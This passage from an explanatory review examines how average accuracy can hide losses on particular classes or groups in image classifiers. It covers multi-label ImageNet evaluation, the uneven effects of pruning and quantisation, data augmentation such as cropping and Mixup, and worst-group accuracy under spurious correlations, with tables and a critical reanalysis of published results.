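In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced such labels, called Reassessed Labels (ReaL), for the whole validation set. They collected candidate labels from the predictions of six models and always included the original label. For about half of the images, the models all agreed with the original label, so the researchers kept it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged whether each candidate was present, and a statistical model combined their answers, allowing for how error-prone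 each person was. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left.

If $V$ is the set of remaining images, $R_i$ the set of accepted labels for image $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's top prediction, then

$$\text{ReaL accuracy} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} \mathbf{1}[\, \hat{y}_i \in R_i \,]$$

The next table sets the ReaL results of Beyer and colleagues beside the top-5 results of Tsipras and colleagues for the same kinds of network:

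| Model | Top-1, original labels | ReaL accuracy | Top-5, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% | 92.9% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.6% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

For ResNet-50, accepting every label that people judged correct adds about 7 points to top-1 accuracy, and allowing five guesses adds about 17. The comparison is rough because ReaL accuracy leaves out the discarded images, but leaving them out cannot explain a difference of about 10 points.

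In the worked example, the first answer became wrong on 500 more images of the subset. Suppose that annotators accept all the reference labels, as well as the new first answer on 100 of those 500 images. Multi-label accuracy on the subset then falls by 40 points, while top-5 accuracy doesn't fall at all. If the model had only switched from "sunglass" to "sunglasses", multi-label accuracy would rightly show no loss. Using multi-label accuracy can change conclusions about real models. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of classes that had lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37 when ReaL labels were used.

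Multi-label accuracy can also hide losses, because it accepts any of the objects labeled in an image. In the ReaL labels, 87% of the images in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor. A model that could no longer recognize desktop computers at all could still score about 87% on this class under the ReaL labels by answering "monitor" for every image in it. Its top-1 accuracy on the class under the original labels would be zero.

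This problem grows as annotators label more objects. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label on 33.3% of the validation images, compared with 14.9% in the ReaL labels, and they warn that multi-label scores are permissive. They therefore also tested models on 38,628 cropped images that each contain exactly one labeled object. EVA-02, the best model they tested, was 91.4% accurate on full images and 77.8% accurate on the crops. Cropping removes some of the surroundings, which may explain part of the drop.

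Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, propose varying the number of guesses instead. If an image has three valid labels, they compare the model's first three predictions with those labels. If it has one, they use only the first prediction, which is as strict as top-1 accuracy. On an image of a desktop computer and a monitor, this method would show that the model no longer had "desktop computer" among its first two predictions.

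Multi-label accuracy needs only one answer per image, so it also works for language models that can read images but don't rank a thousand labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabeled 625 ImageNet classes and compared scores under the old and new labels. GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 90.1% to 90.0%. The gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. The new scores also depend on how researchers score the 4.3% of images that have no valid label. Kisel and colleagues count every prediction on them as correct, whereas Beyer and colleagues and Volkov and colleagues leave such images out.

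## Pruned and quantised image classifiers

Developers usually accept a compressed model if its average accuracy has hardly fallen, so compression is a natural place to look for hidden losses. Hooker and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to find out whether the small average loss from pruning and quantisation is spread evenly or concentrated on certain classes and images. They concluded that a small part of the data accounts for most of the lost accuracy. Their evidence is strong for heavy pruning, but most of the changes they counted under mild compression could have come from retraining the networks.

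### Thirty networks per setting

Retraining alone changes many predictions, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained 30 networks for each combination of image set and compression setting. They pruned gradually during training, removing the smallest weights first, and quantised after training.

For each class, they asked whether its accuracy had moved by more or less than overall accuracy. If $A_{c,k}$ is the accuracy of network $k$ on class $c$ and $A_k$ is its overall accuracy, the quantity of interest is $D_{c,k} = A_{c,k} - A_k$. If pruning lowers overall accuracy by 2 points and accuracy on rock crabs by 10, then $D$ for rock crabs falls by 8. Welch's t-test compares the 30 values from the compressed networks with the 30 from the uncompressed ones:

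$$t = \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{compressed}} - \bar{D}_{\text{uncompressed}}}{\sqrt{s_1^2/30 + s_0^2/30}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of $D$ within the two sets. The researchers counted a class as significantly shifted if a difference at least this large would arise no more than 5% of the time by chance.

A statistically significant shift can still be small. With 30 networks in each group, the test detects a shift of about half a standard deviation. If $D$ for some class has a standard deviation of 3 points across training runs, the test can detect an average shift of 1.5 points, which is less than one of the class's 50 images.

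To study individual images, the researchers counted PIEs, defined here as images for which the most frequent prediction of the 30 compressed networks differs from that of the 30 uncompressed ones. This definition ignores the reference label, so the prediction for a PIE may have changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong label to another.

### Results on ImageNet

| Compression | Top-1 | Top-5 | Significantly shifted classes (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
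|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | 93.25% | – | – |
| 30% pruning | 76.46% | 93.17% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruning | 75.87% | 92.86% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruning | 75.02% | 92.43% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruning | 72.60% | 91.10% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 93.25% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers, dynamic range | 76.10% | 92.94% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit integers, fixed point | 76.46% | 93.16% | 119 | 2,093 |

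At 90% pruning, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 points, a drop large enough to notice in the average. The change is better hidden at 50% and 70% pruning. At 50%, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.8 points and top-5 accuracy by only 0.4, while 170 classes moved significantly away from the average. At 70%, top-1 accuracy fell by 1.7 points and top-5 accuracy by only 0.8, while 372 classes moved significantly away from the average.

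These classes include some that did better than average. A workshop paper on the same experiments, *What Does a Pruned Deep Neural Network "Forget"?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2020), reports that more of the significant shifts were upward than downward, but that the downward ones were larger. This is partly because overall accuracy on ImageNet is the mean of the class accuracies, so the shifts of all 1,000 classes must add up to zero, and if fewer classes shift downward, they have to shift further. A class can also shift upward while losing accuracy. At 90% pruning, a class that lost 2 points shifted upward because the average loss was 4 points. The workshop paper gives the same accuracies and PIE counts but 582 significant classes at 90% pruning instead of 637, so the class count depends somewhat on the details of the analysis.

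At the same top-1 accuracy of 76.46%, fixed-point quantisation shifted 119 classes and 30% pruning shifted only 68. Hooker and colleagues suggest that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, but they base this on 90% pruning, which shifted 637 classes and also reduced overall accuracy far more than quantisation did.

The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Two of its ten classes shifted significantly at 90% pruning, and one or none did at lower levels. Hooker and colleagues suspect that a pruned network still has enough weights for such a simple task.

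### How much of this is noise

A test with a 5% threshold will flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if compression has no effect on any class. The 58 classes flagged for 16-bit storage are close to that number, and the 68 flagged at 30% pruning are not far above it. Chance can explain at most about a third of the 170 classes flagged at 50% pruning, and very few of the 637 at 90%.

Some images become PIEs by chance, and the 16-bit networks give a rough idea of how many. Rounding weights to 16 bits lowered top-1 accuracy by only 0.03 points and left top-5 accuracy unchanged, yet 2,019 images were PIEs. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each compression method, so most of these changes probably come from the new random starts. If the networks are evenly split between "rock crab" and "fiddler crab" on a photograph, the most frequent answers of two sets of 30 will differ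 about half the time, even without compression.

By this measure, pruning 30% of the weights had no detectable effect on individual images, since it produced fewer PIEs than 16-bit storage did. The counts for 50% pruning and both kinds of 8-bit storage are less than 10% above the 16-bit count. Pruning 70% of the weights produced about 1,050 more PIEs than 16-bit storage, and pruning 90% produced about 3,100 more, differences too large to dismiss. A second set of 30 uncompressed networks would have been a better control because it would have involved no rounding.

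### What people saw in the flagged images

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to inspect 1,230 ImageNet images, half of them PIEs, without telling them which were which:

| Property of the image | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Requires telling very similar classes apart | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Corrupted, for example by blur or overlaid text | 13.7% | 14.4% |
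| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The largest difference is in images that involve very similar classes, like the two crabs. Corrupted images were about equally common in both groups, so poor image quality doesn't explain why these photographs were sensitive to pruning.

The wrong labels and extra objects are also a reason not to count every PIE as damage. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a switch from one label to the other may make no difference to a user.

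### Which group looks harmed

CelebA's photographs are labelled by sex and age, so researchers can trace a loss to groups of people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* for networks that classify whether a celebrity's hair is blond. At 50% pruning, average accuracy rose from 94.73% to 94.81%, but the networks' most frequent prediction changed for 638 images. With only two classes, each change either corrected an error or introduced one, so there must have been many of both.

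For 95% pruning, the paper gives error rates by group, averaged over ten networks. A false positive is a person with other hair whom the network labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person whom it labels not blond. The last column below converts the changes into images, using the workshop paper's counts of each group in the test set:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change | Additional errors |
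|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | +0.46 | +49.5% | about 35 |
| False positives, women | 4.12% | 4.39% | +0.27 | +6.3% | about 26 |
| False negatives, men | 62.65% | 67.92% | +5.27 | +8.4% | about 9 |
| False negatives, women | 19.09% | 26.78% | +7.69 | +40.3% | about 191 |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | +0.58 | +24.5% | about 44 |
| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.92% | +1.77 | +24.7% | about 217 |

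Which sex pruning appears to harm more depends on the error measure. The relative increase in false positives was eight times as large for men as for women, but the relative increase in false negatives was almost five times as large for women as for men. For all errors combined, the relative increases were nearly identical, but the error rate rose three times as much for women in percentage points. About 191 of the roughly 261 additional errors came from labeling blond women as not blond.

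Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues emphasize the men's false positives. They link the uneven effect to how rarely a combination of attributes appears in the training data, where blond women make up 14% of the images and blond men 0.85%. But the false positives are men who are not blond, and such men are common, making up 7,535 of the 19,962 test images. Blond men are rare, but their error rate rose less than that of blond women by either measure. Most of the errors on blond men were already present before pruning, when the networks missed 63% of them, about 113 of the 180 in the test set. After pruning, the networks missed about 9 more.

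The results for age are easier to interpret, because older people fared worse on every count. Their false positive rate rose from 3.18% to 4.32%, while that of younger people rose only from 2.59% to 2.67%. Older people's false negative rate rose by 8.7 points, compared with 7.2 for younger people. Older men account for about 32 of the 35 additional false positives among men, perhaps because gray hair is easy to mistake for blond. A similar breakdown isn't possible for women, because the paper's figures for older and younger women duplicate those for all older and all younger people, evidently by mistake.

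### Accuracy on the flagged faces

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues renamed PIEs "Compression Identified Exemplars", since quantisation can produce them as well. They report that accuracy on these images is far below overall accuracy, by 45.86 points for the uncompressed networks and by 52.51 points at 99% pruning. Subtracting these gaps from overall accuracy gives the accuracy on the flagged images before and after. A table in the same paper gives a slightly higher figure for the pruned networks, hence the range:

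| | Uncompressed | 99% pruning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 94.7% | 91.0% | 3.7 points |
| Flagged images | about 49% | 38% to 40% | 9 to 10 points |

Pruning therefore reduced accuracy by about two and a half times as many percentage points on the flagged images as over all images, but most of the 52.51-point gap existed before pruning. The error rate rose proportionally more over all images (about 70%) than on the flagged ones (about 20%).

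The selection method also guarantees some concentration of the loss in the flagged images. An image is flagged when pruning changes the most frequent answer of the 30 networks. If a system always gave that answer, any change in its accuracy would come entirely from flagged images, even if pruning affected images at random. The definition doesn't determine which kinds of images are flagged, so the over-representation of certain groups among them is more informative than the concentration of the loss.

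The CelebA figures have two further problems. In the 2019 paper, the accuracies on PIEs are captioned as those of uncompressed networks, but the overall accuracy in the CelebA rows falls from 94.76% to 90.97% as pruning increases, so those rows must describe pruned networks. (The ImageNet rows have a constant overall accuracy and fit the caption.) The counts of flagged faces are also too high for the test set. The paper reports 8,754 at 99% pruning, and an error rate of 60% on them would mean about 5,250 errors, but the pruned networks make only about 1,800 errors on the whole test set. The counts may come from a larger collection of images, in which case the 638 changed predictions at 50% pruning can't be read as 3.2% of the test set. The workshop paper reports only 76 PIEs among the 19,962 test images. Of these, 43 show blond people, who make up 13% of the test set, and 5 show blond older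 men, of whom the test set has 62.

Another weakness of the rule is that it flags an image only when the most frequent label changes. An image is a PIE if the vote between two labels shifts from 16 against 14 to 14 against 16, but not if the top label drops from 30 votes to 16. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the taxicab distance, which adds up the changes in the number of votes for each label. It is 4 in the first case and 28 in the second. An auditor can rank all the images by this distance and inspect those at the top, without needing labels for sex or age.

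### Newer vision models

The original experiments used convolutional networks, which were standard in 2019. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 83.7% on ImageNet, and then trained it further to recover accuracy. Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same further training, a step usually called finetuning. This is the control that makes it possible to separate the effect of pruning from the effect of simply training again:

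| Model | Top-1 | Same prediction as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 100% |
| Finetuned, not pruned | 81.6% | 90.0% |
| 70% pruning, then finetuned | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| 90% pruning, then finetuned | 61.5% | 65.1% |

Finetuning alone changed the prediction on 10% of the images, and pruning 70% of the weights before finetuning raised this to only 12.2%. Changes in class accuracy followed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points from finetuning alone and a further 5.7 from 70% pruning.

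Zhang tested how much of this difference between classes was real by splitting each class's images into halves and calculating the loss on each half. If some classes really lose more than others, the losses on the two halves should be correlated across classes. The correlation was 0.70 at 90% pruning and 0.49 at 70%, so the differences were mostly real at 90% and much noisier at 70%. At 90% pruning, two pruning methods also damaged largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

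These checks complement those of Hooker and colleagues, who trained thirty networks per setting to average out the randomness of training but tested every network on the same 50 images of each class. Splitting the images checks whether the result depends on those particular images, but not whether another training run would damage other classes. In both studies, the uneven effect is clear at 90% pruning and much weaker at mild or moderate levels. At 90% pruning, DeiT-III's average accuracy was 20 points lower than the finetuned control's, so the average hardly hid the effect.

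Moderate pruning can still greatly reduce accuracy on a single class if the model is not trained further. When Zhang pruned 70% of the weights in one step, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Of the 100 classes in the experiment, this one had the largest drop in the probability of the correct label.

Not every study finds that pruning increases bias. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that gradual pruning can remove 90% to 95% of the weights without a significant increase in any of its bias measures. When bias does increase, the paper attributes the increase to pruned models being less certain of their answers. It proposes adjusting decision thresholds and overriding the model's decision for sensitive images.

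*Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed whole layers instead of single weights and found a more extreme failure. On a task with three classes, the pruned model gave every image the same label. Its accuracy was still 41.67%, the share of images in the largest class, while the mean of the three class accuracies was one third. Pruning may not be the cause of every weak class, though. On six unbalanced image sets in the same study, accuracy was on average 9.2 points above macro F1, which weights all classes equally, even before pruning.

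### Proposed causes

Hooker and colleagues suggest that a network uses much of its capacity for rare and atypical images, so removing weights affects those images first. The over-representation of blond people among the PIEs fits this idea, but blond men lost less accuracy than blond women, which doesn't fit. Rarity is also an incomplete explanation for ImageNet, where the classes are roughly equal in size, so it would have to apply to unusual images within a class.

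Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical account. It concerns a group's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, which is high when the model gives the right labels low probabilities. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $\bar{\theta}$ the pruned ones and $R(a)$ the increase in the loss of group $a$. Then

$$R(a) \le \|g_a\| \, \|\bar{\theta} - \theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda(H_a) \, \|\bar{\theta} - \theta\|^2 + O(\|\bar{\theta} - \theta\|^3)$$

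The gradient $g_a$ describes how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move away from $\theta$. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, $\lambda(H_a)$, measures the curvature of the loss. The distance $\|\bar{\theta} - \theta\|$ is the same for all groups, so their bounds can differ only because of the gradient and the curvature.

Small groups tend to have steep slopes, as the case of two groups shows. Suppose the groups have $n_a$ and $n_b$ training examples, and their losses have slopes $g_a$ and $g_b$. Training stops where the overall loss is flat, so $n_a g_a + n_b g_b = 0$. The two slopes therefore point in opposite directions, and if one group is six times as large as the other, the smaller group's slope is six times as steep. A small change in the weights then raises one group's loss and lowers the other's, and these effects cancel in the overall average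 because training stopped where that average was flat.

Curvature depends partly on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary. For tasks with two classes, Tran and colleagues derive a bound on curvature that includes the term $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the predicted probability of one class. This term is 0.25 when the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 when it gives one class a probability of 0.99. Images that the model classified with low confidence are therefore more sensitive to pruning, which agrees with what people saw in the PIEs.

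An upper bound can't establish that pruning will hurt a group with a steep slope. The slope could equally well point the other way, so that pruning helps the small group and hurts the large one. Tran and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on UTK-Face, a set of face photographs on which their networks predicted ethnicity. Accuracy on images of White people, who made up 42% of the set, held steady or rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy on the group labeled "Others", 7% of the images, started lower and fell sharply.

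On DeiT-III, Zhang found that gradient size predicted a class's loss of accuracy better than the other factors from earlier work, but only modestly, with rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.38 across five pruned models. Zhang got more direct evidence by identifying each class's circuit, a small set of the network's parts that is enough to reproduce its decisions about that class, and then restoring pruned weights. Restoring those inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, summed over 100 classes, while restoring equally many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The alligator class returned to 92% accuracy when its own circuit was restored. So the damage to a class comes largely from removing weights that the network needed for decisions about that class, and less from general harm to the network.

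Some of the damage may also be avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices. It attributes most of the uneven damage in those networks to pruning each layer separately, though a smaller part seems intrinsic to pruning. The usual method in image studies leaves the first layer unpruned, so this finding doesn't explain their results. But it is a reason to try another pruning method before accepting the loss of a class in exchange for a smaller model.

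### Training the compressed model to agree with the original

A more general remedy is to penalize disagreement with the original model. After pruning, developers normally train a network further on the reference labels, which rewards right answers regardless of whether the original gave them. Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression*, added a loss that compares the raw scores $\bar{z}$ of the compressed network with the scores $z$ of the original:

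$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \| \bar{z}(x_i) - z(x_i) \|^2$$

They tested it on a ResNet-50 with a top-1 accuracy of 76.01% on ImageNet. The paper gives the accuracies, all disagreements and the negative flips, and the other two columns follow from these:

| Training after compression | Top-1 | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong label | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
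| Existing method | 76.35% | 1,185 | 1,355 | 1,951 | 4,491 |
| Matching scores only | 76.13% | 500 | 560 | 830 | 1,890 |
| Matching scores and labels | 76.48% | 704 | 939 | 1,268 | 2,911 |

Compression with the existing method raised accuracy by 0.34 points but turned 1,185 right answers into wrong ones, which are negative flips, on 2.4% of the images. Matching the scores cut both the disagreements and the negative flips by a factor of 2.4, leaving negative flips on 1.0% of the images. Accuracy was still above the original model's but slightly below the existing method's, because the new training also prevented many improvements. Using scores and labels together gave the best accuracy of the three methods and 41% fewer negative flips than the existing method. Yan and colleagues estimated that retraining alone produces negative flips on 5.2% of the images.

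The remedy doesn't always work. For one network on CIFAR-10, matching scores alone increased the disagreements from 472 to 576 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The remedy also doesn't fix failures the original model already had, so a compressed network that agreed perfectly with the original on CelebA would still miss 63% of the blond men.

Tran and colleagues address such failures by requiring every group to have the same loss during training. In one experiment on UTK-Face with 90% pruning, applying this requirement after pruning narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 points to 5.0, but lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. With 70% pruning, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and widened the gap by about one point.

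## Training changes that raise the average and lower some classes or groups

Unlike pruning and quantisation, some training changes are meant to raise average accuracy, and they do, but they also lower accuracy on some classes. The best-studied example is data augmentation, which means training a network on randomly altered copies of its images, such as mirrored, recolored or cropped ones. This makes the training set more varied, and most modern image classifiers rely on it.

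### Random resized crop

The most common augmentation cuts a random rectangle out of each training image and resizes it to a standard size, keeping the label. For an image of $h$ by $w$ pixels, the procedure draws the share of the area to keep, $s$, and an aspect ratio $r$ between 3/4 and 4/3. The crop then measures

$$\sqrt{s\,h\,w\,r} \;\times\; \sqrt{s\,h\,w/r}$$

pixels. The value of $s$ lies between a lower bound and 100%, and a smaller lower bound means stronger augmentation. The usual lower bound is 8%. A square crop with 8% of a square image's area is only 28% as wide as the image, so a crop from a photograph of a car may contain nothing but a wheel.

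Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with lower bounds on crop size from 100% down to 8% of the image, and averaged 20 networks for each setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops became tighter, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on the class "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". A loss of 22 points is 11 of a class's 50 validation images, and with 20 networks per setting, random initialization is very unlikely to explain it.

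These are extreme cases. To find out how many classes lost accuracy, Balestriero and colleagues tested, for each class, the hypothesis that cropping had raised its accuracy. They rejected it for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence and for 2.6% (26 classes) at 99%. Chance would produce at most about 10 rejections at the 99% level, so most of the 26 losses are probably real.

The losses also carried over to another task. The researchers froze the ImageNet networks and trained only a new last layer on the iNaturalist image set, which has 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had used random crops. One class picked from 10,000 is weak evidence of the typical effect, but a developer who downloads a trained network may get one with such a loss without knowing how its makers cropped their images.

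### How a wheel becomes a car

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the losses to pairs of similar classes. For example, when a tight crop of a car contains only a wheel, its label is still "car". The network therefore learns to label pictures that look like wheels as "car", and its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Cropping the photographs of cars causes this loss, even if the photographs of wheels are good training examples.

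To find such pairs, they measured how often networks gave images of one class the label of another, and how this changed with the strength of cropping. They left out animals, whose labels are less reliable, and sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four kinds. The third column gives the share of images with the first label that also have the second, according to human annotators:

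| Kind of confusion | Example | Images with both labels | Share of confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical classes | sunglass, sunglasses | 87% | 16% |
| Objects that appear together | sandbar, seashore | 64% | 21% |
| Similar but distinct objects | frying pan, wok | 9% | 53% |
| Unrelated objects | bath towel, pillow | almost none | 10% |

Switching from "sunglass" to "sunglasses" does no harm. When two objects appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard in the same photograph, either label is reasonable. But a crop may leave only the mortarboard in an image labeled "academic gown", and a network trained on such crops may then mistakenly label a mortarboard by itself "academic gown". Confusing a bath towel with a pillow is also a mistake, and it appears only with strong cropping.

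Scarce training data adds to the problem. ImageNet has 104 classes with fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of them were on the lists of most affected classes. Those lists include at most 100 of the 1,000 classes, so the smaller classes were at least twice as likely as the average class to be on them.

The average doesn't always hide these losses. In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) trained networks on much smaller images, where cropping soon removes what identifies the object. On a set of clothing pictures, accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed about 10% of the image, and was near zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals was still rising at 10% and peaked at 99.4% when crops removed 36%. Average accuracy also fell under strong cropping, so a developer who tuned the crops by the average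 would have chosen weaker crops.

### How many of the losses are real

Since some confusions are harmless, Kirichenko and colleagues scored their networks again with the ReaL labels, which accept any object that annotators found in the image. They defined the loss of class $k$ as its best accuracy at any lower bound $s$ minus its accuracy at the usual 8%:

$$\Delta a_k = \max_s a_k(s) - a_k(8\%)$$

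With the ReaL labels, 37 classes lost more than 4 points, down from 83 with the original labels, and no class lost more than 11. The 50 classes with the largest losses on the original labels lost about 5 points on average, but only 1 point when any correct label counted.

The barn spider class changed the most. In these experiments, its accuracy on the original labels fell from 63% to 47% as the lower bound went from 70% to 8%, but its accuracy on the ReaL labels was highest when the lower bound was 8%. So the class that Balestriero and colleagues cited as a warning in their summary had apparently not become less accurate, because the networks had switched to predicting labels that annotators also accepted.

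But the 1-point figure understates the remaining problem, because it describes classes chosen for their losses on the original labels. Some of the 37 classes that lost more than 4 points on the ReaL labels are not among them. ReaL labels can also hide a loss, as with the desktop computers and their monitors.

Random differences between training runs cause an error in the other direction. The loss $\Delta a_k$ can't be negative, and it compares the best of several noisy results with a single one, so most classes would show a small loss even if cropping had no effect. A four-point loss is only two images, so a few of the 83 classes, and a few of the 37, may have been counted by chance.

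### Treating the class that absorbs the errors

Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the classes that random cropping harms by applying it only to classes that had gained from it. The exempt classes still lost accuracy at the same pace as before. The researchers explain that augmentation constrains what the whole network learns, and that exempting 1% to 5% of the classes hardly loosens this constraint.

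The car and wheel classes suggest a more specific reason. Even if wheels are exempt, the training set still contains tight crops of cars that look like wheels. The exemption may even make things worse, because extreme close-ups of wheels then appear only under the label "car".

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore cropped the cars less. For each class $l$ they counted false positives, which are images of other classes that the network assigned to $l$, and selected the classes whose false positives had grown most under strong cropping. They then gave each of these classes the lower bound with the fewest errors of both kinds:

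$$s^*_l = \arg\min_s \,[\, FP_l(s) + FN_l(s) \,]$$

The false negatives, $FN_l$, are images of class $l$ that the network missed. The formula includes them because the class "car" itself benefits from cropping, and removing cropping entirely would make the network miss more cars.

| Training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual crops (lower bound 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
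| Milder crops (lower bound 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No crops for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 absorbing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Adjusting 50 absorbing classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.4 points, a little under half of what they had lost, and lowered the overall average by 0.1 points. Exempting the harmed classes instead lowered their accuracy by another 11 points. This contrast is the best evidence for the car-and-wheel explanation. A similar adjustment to only 10 classes raised a vision transformer's accuracy on its harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. The researchers chose the adjustments by looking at errors on the validation images, so the gains on new photographs may be somewhat smaller.

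Overlapping crops can't explain all the unequal effects on classes. Balestriero and colleagues also varied weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't change the images. On ResNet-50, they could reject the hypothesis of a gain for 30% of the classes, compared with 4.5% for cropping. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, the figures were 79% for weight decay and 0.1% for cropping. If 79% of the classes didn't gain, the average probably didn't rise much, so this may not be a hidden loss. But it still means that a general constraint on the network can affect classes unequally without any misleading crops.

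### Blending two images

Another popular augmentation, Mixup, blends two training images and their labels. A picture that is 60% dolphin and 40% lamp gets a label with the same proportions. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, compared networks trained with and without it, averaging at least five for each setting. They also tried leaving a random share of the training data unblended:

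| Training | Average accuracy | Classes that lost accuracy | Mean loss in those classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no blending | 78.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, Mixup | 80.4% | 24 of 100 | 2.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, Mixup with 40% unblended | 80.7% | 18 of 100 | 1.5 points |
| ImageNet, no blending | 76.9% | – | – |
| ImageNet, Mixup | 77.8% | 332 of 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| ImageNet, Mixup with 10% unblended | 77.9% | 316 of 1,000 | 2.1 points |

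On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 100 test images each, accuracy on beetles rose by 7.3 points and accuracy on dolphins fell by 6.7. The count of 332 ImageNet classes includes any fall, however small, which makes the losses seem worse than they are. A loss of 2.2 points is about one image in 50, and many of these classes might show no loss if someone trained another five networks.

Lee and colleagues found a partial cause of the losses by testing an already trained network on increasingly blended images. In most cases, the network stopped predicting the right label at weaker blends for classes that Mixup had harmed. Leaving some images unblended during training both reduced the losses and raised the average, at least on CIFAR-100.

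The losses may also fall on examples that don't form a class, in which case per-class accuracy could miss them too. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a finding by Kaplun and others that a model can get worse on some examples during training while its average accuracy improves.

### Larger models and spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. In CelebA, for example, most blond people are women. In Waterbirds, an artificial image set, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network can do well on average by using the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds on land.

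Researchers measure such failures by dividing the test set into groups, each with one label and one value of the misleading attribute, and reporting the lowest accuracy:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g$$

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured error on the worst group as they made models larger. They weighted the training examples so that every group counted equally. Widening a network for CelebA lowered its average error but raised its worst-group error from 25.6% to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, a fairly small model had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

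The largest networks had their highest error rate on blond men, even though they had labeled every blond man in the training set correctly. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A small network can't memorize many faces, so if blond men carry a lot of weight in training, it has to find features that work for them as well. A large network can use the shortcut for most people and memorize the few exceptions, which doesn't help it label new blond men.

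They tested this explanation on artificial data with 3,000 training points, 90% of which followed the shortcut. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equal in size, large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size lowered accuracy on the worst group only when training gave small groups extra weight. With ordinary training, accuracy on that group was low at every model size, and a larger model didn't lower it further.

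Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined ordinary training more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* and found that larger models never lowered worst-group accuracy. Size made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds and the language task MultiNLI, larger models helped if they had first been trained on another data set. Newer models may also help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for DeBERTa-v3 than for the older language model BERT.

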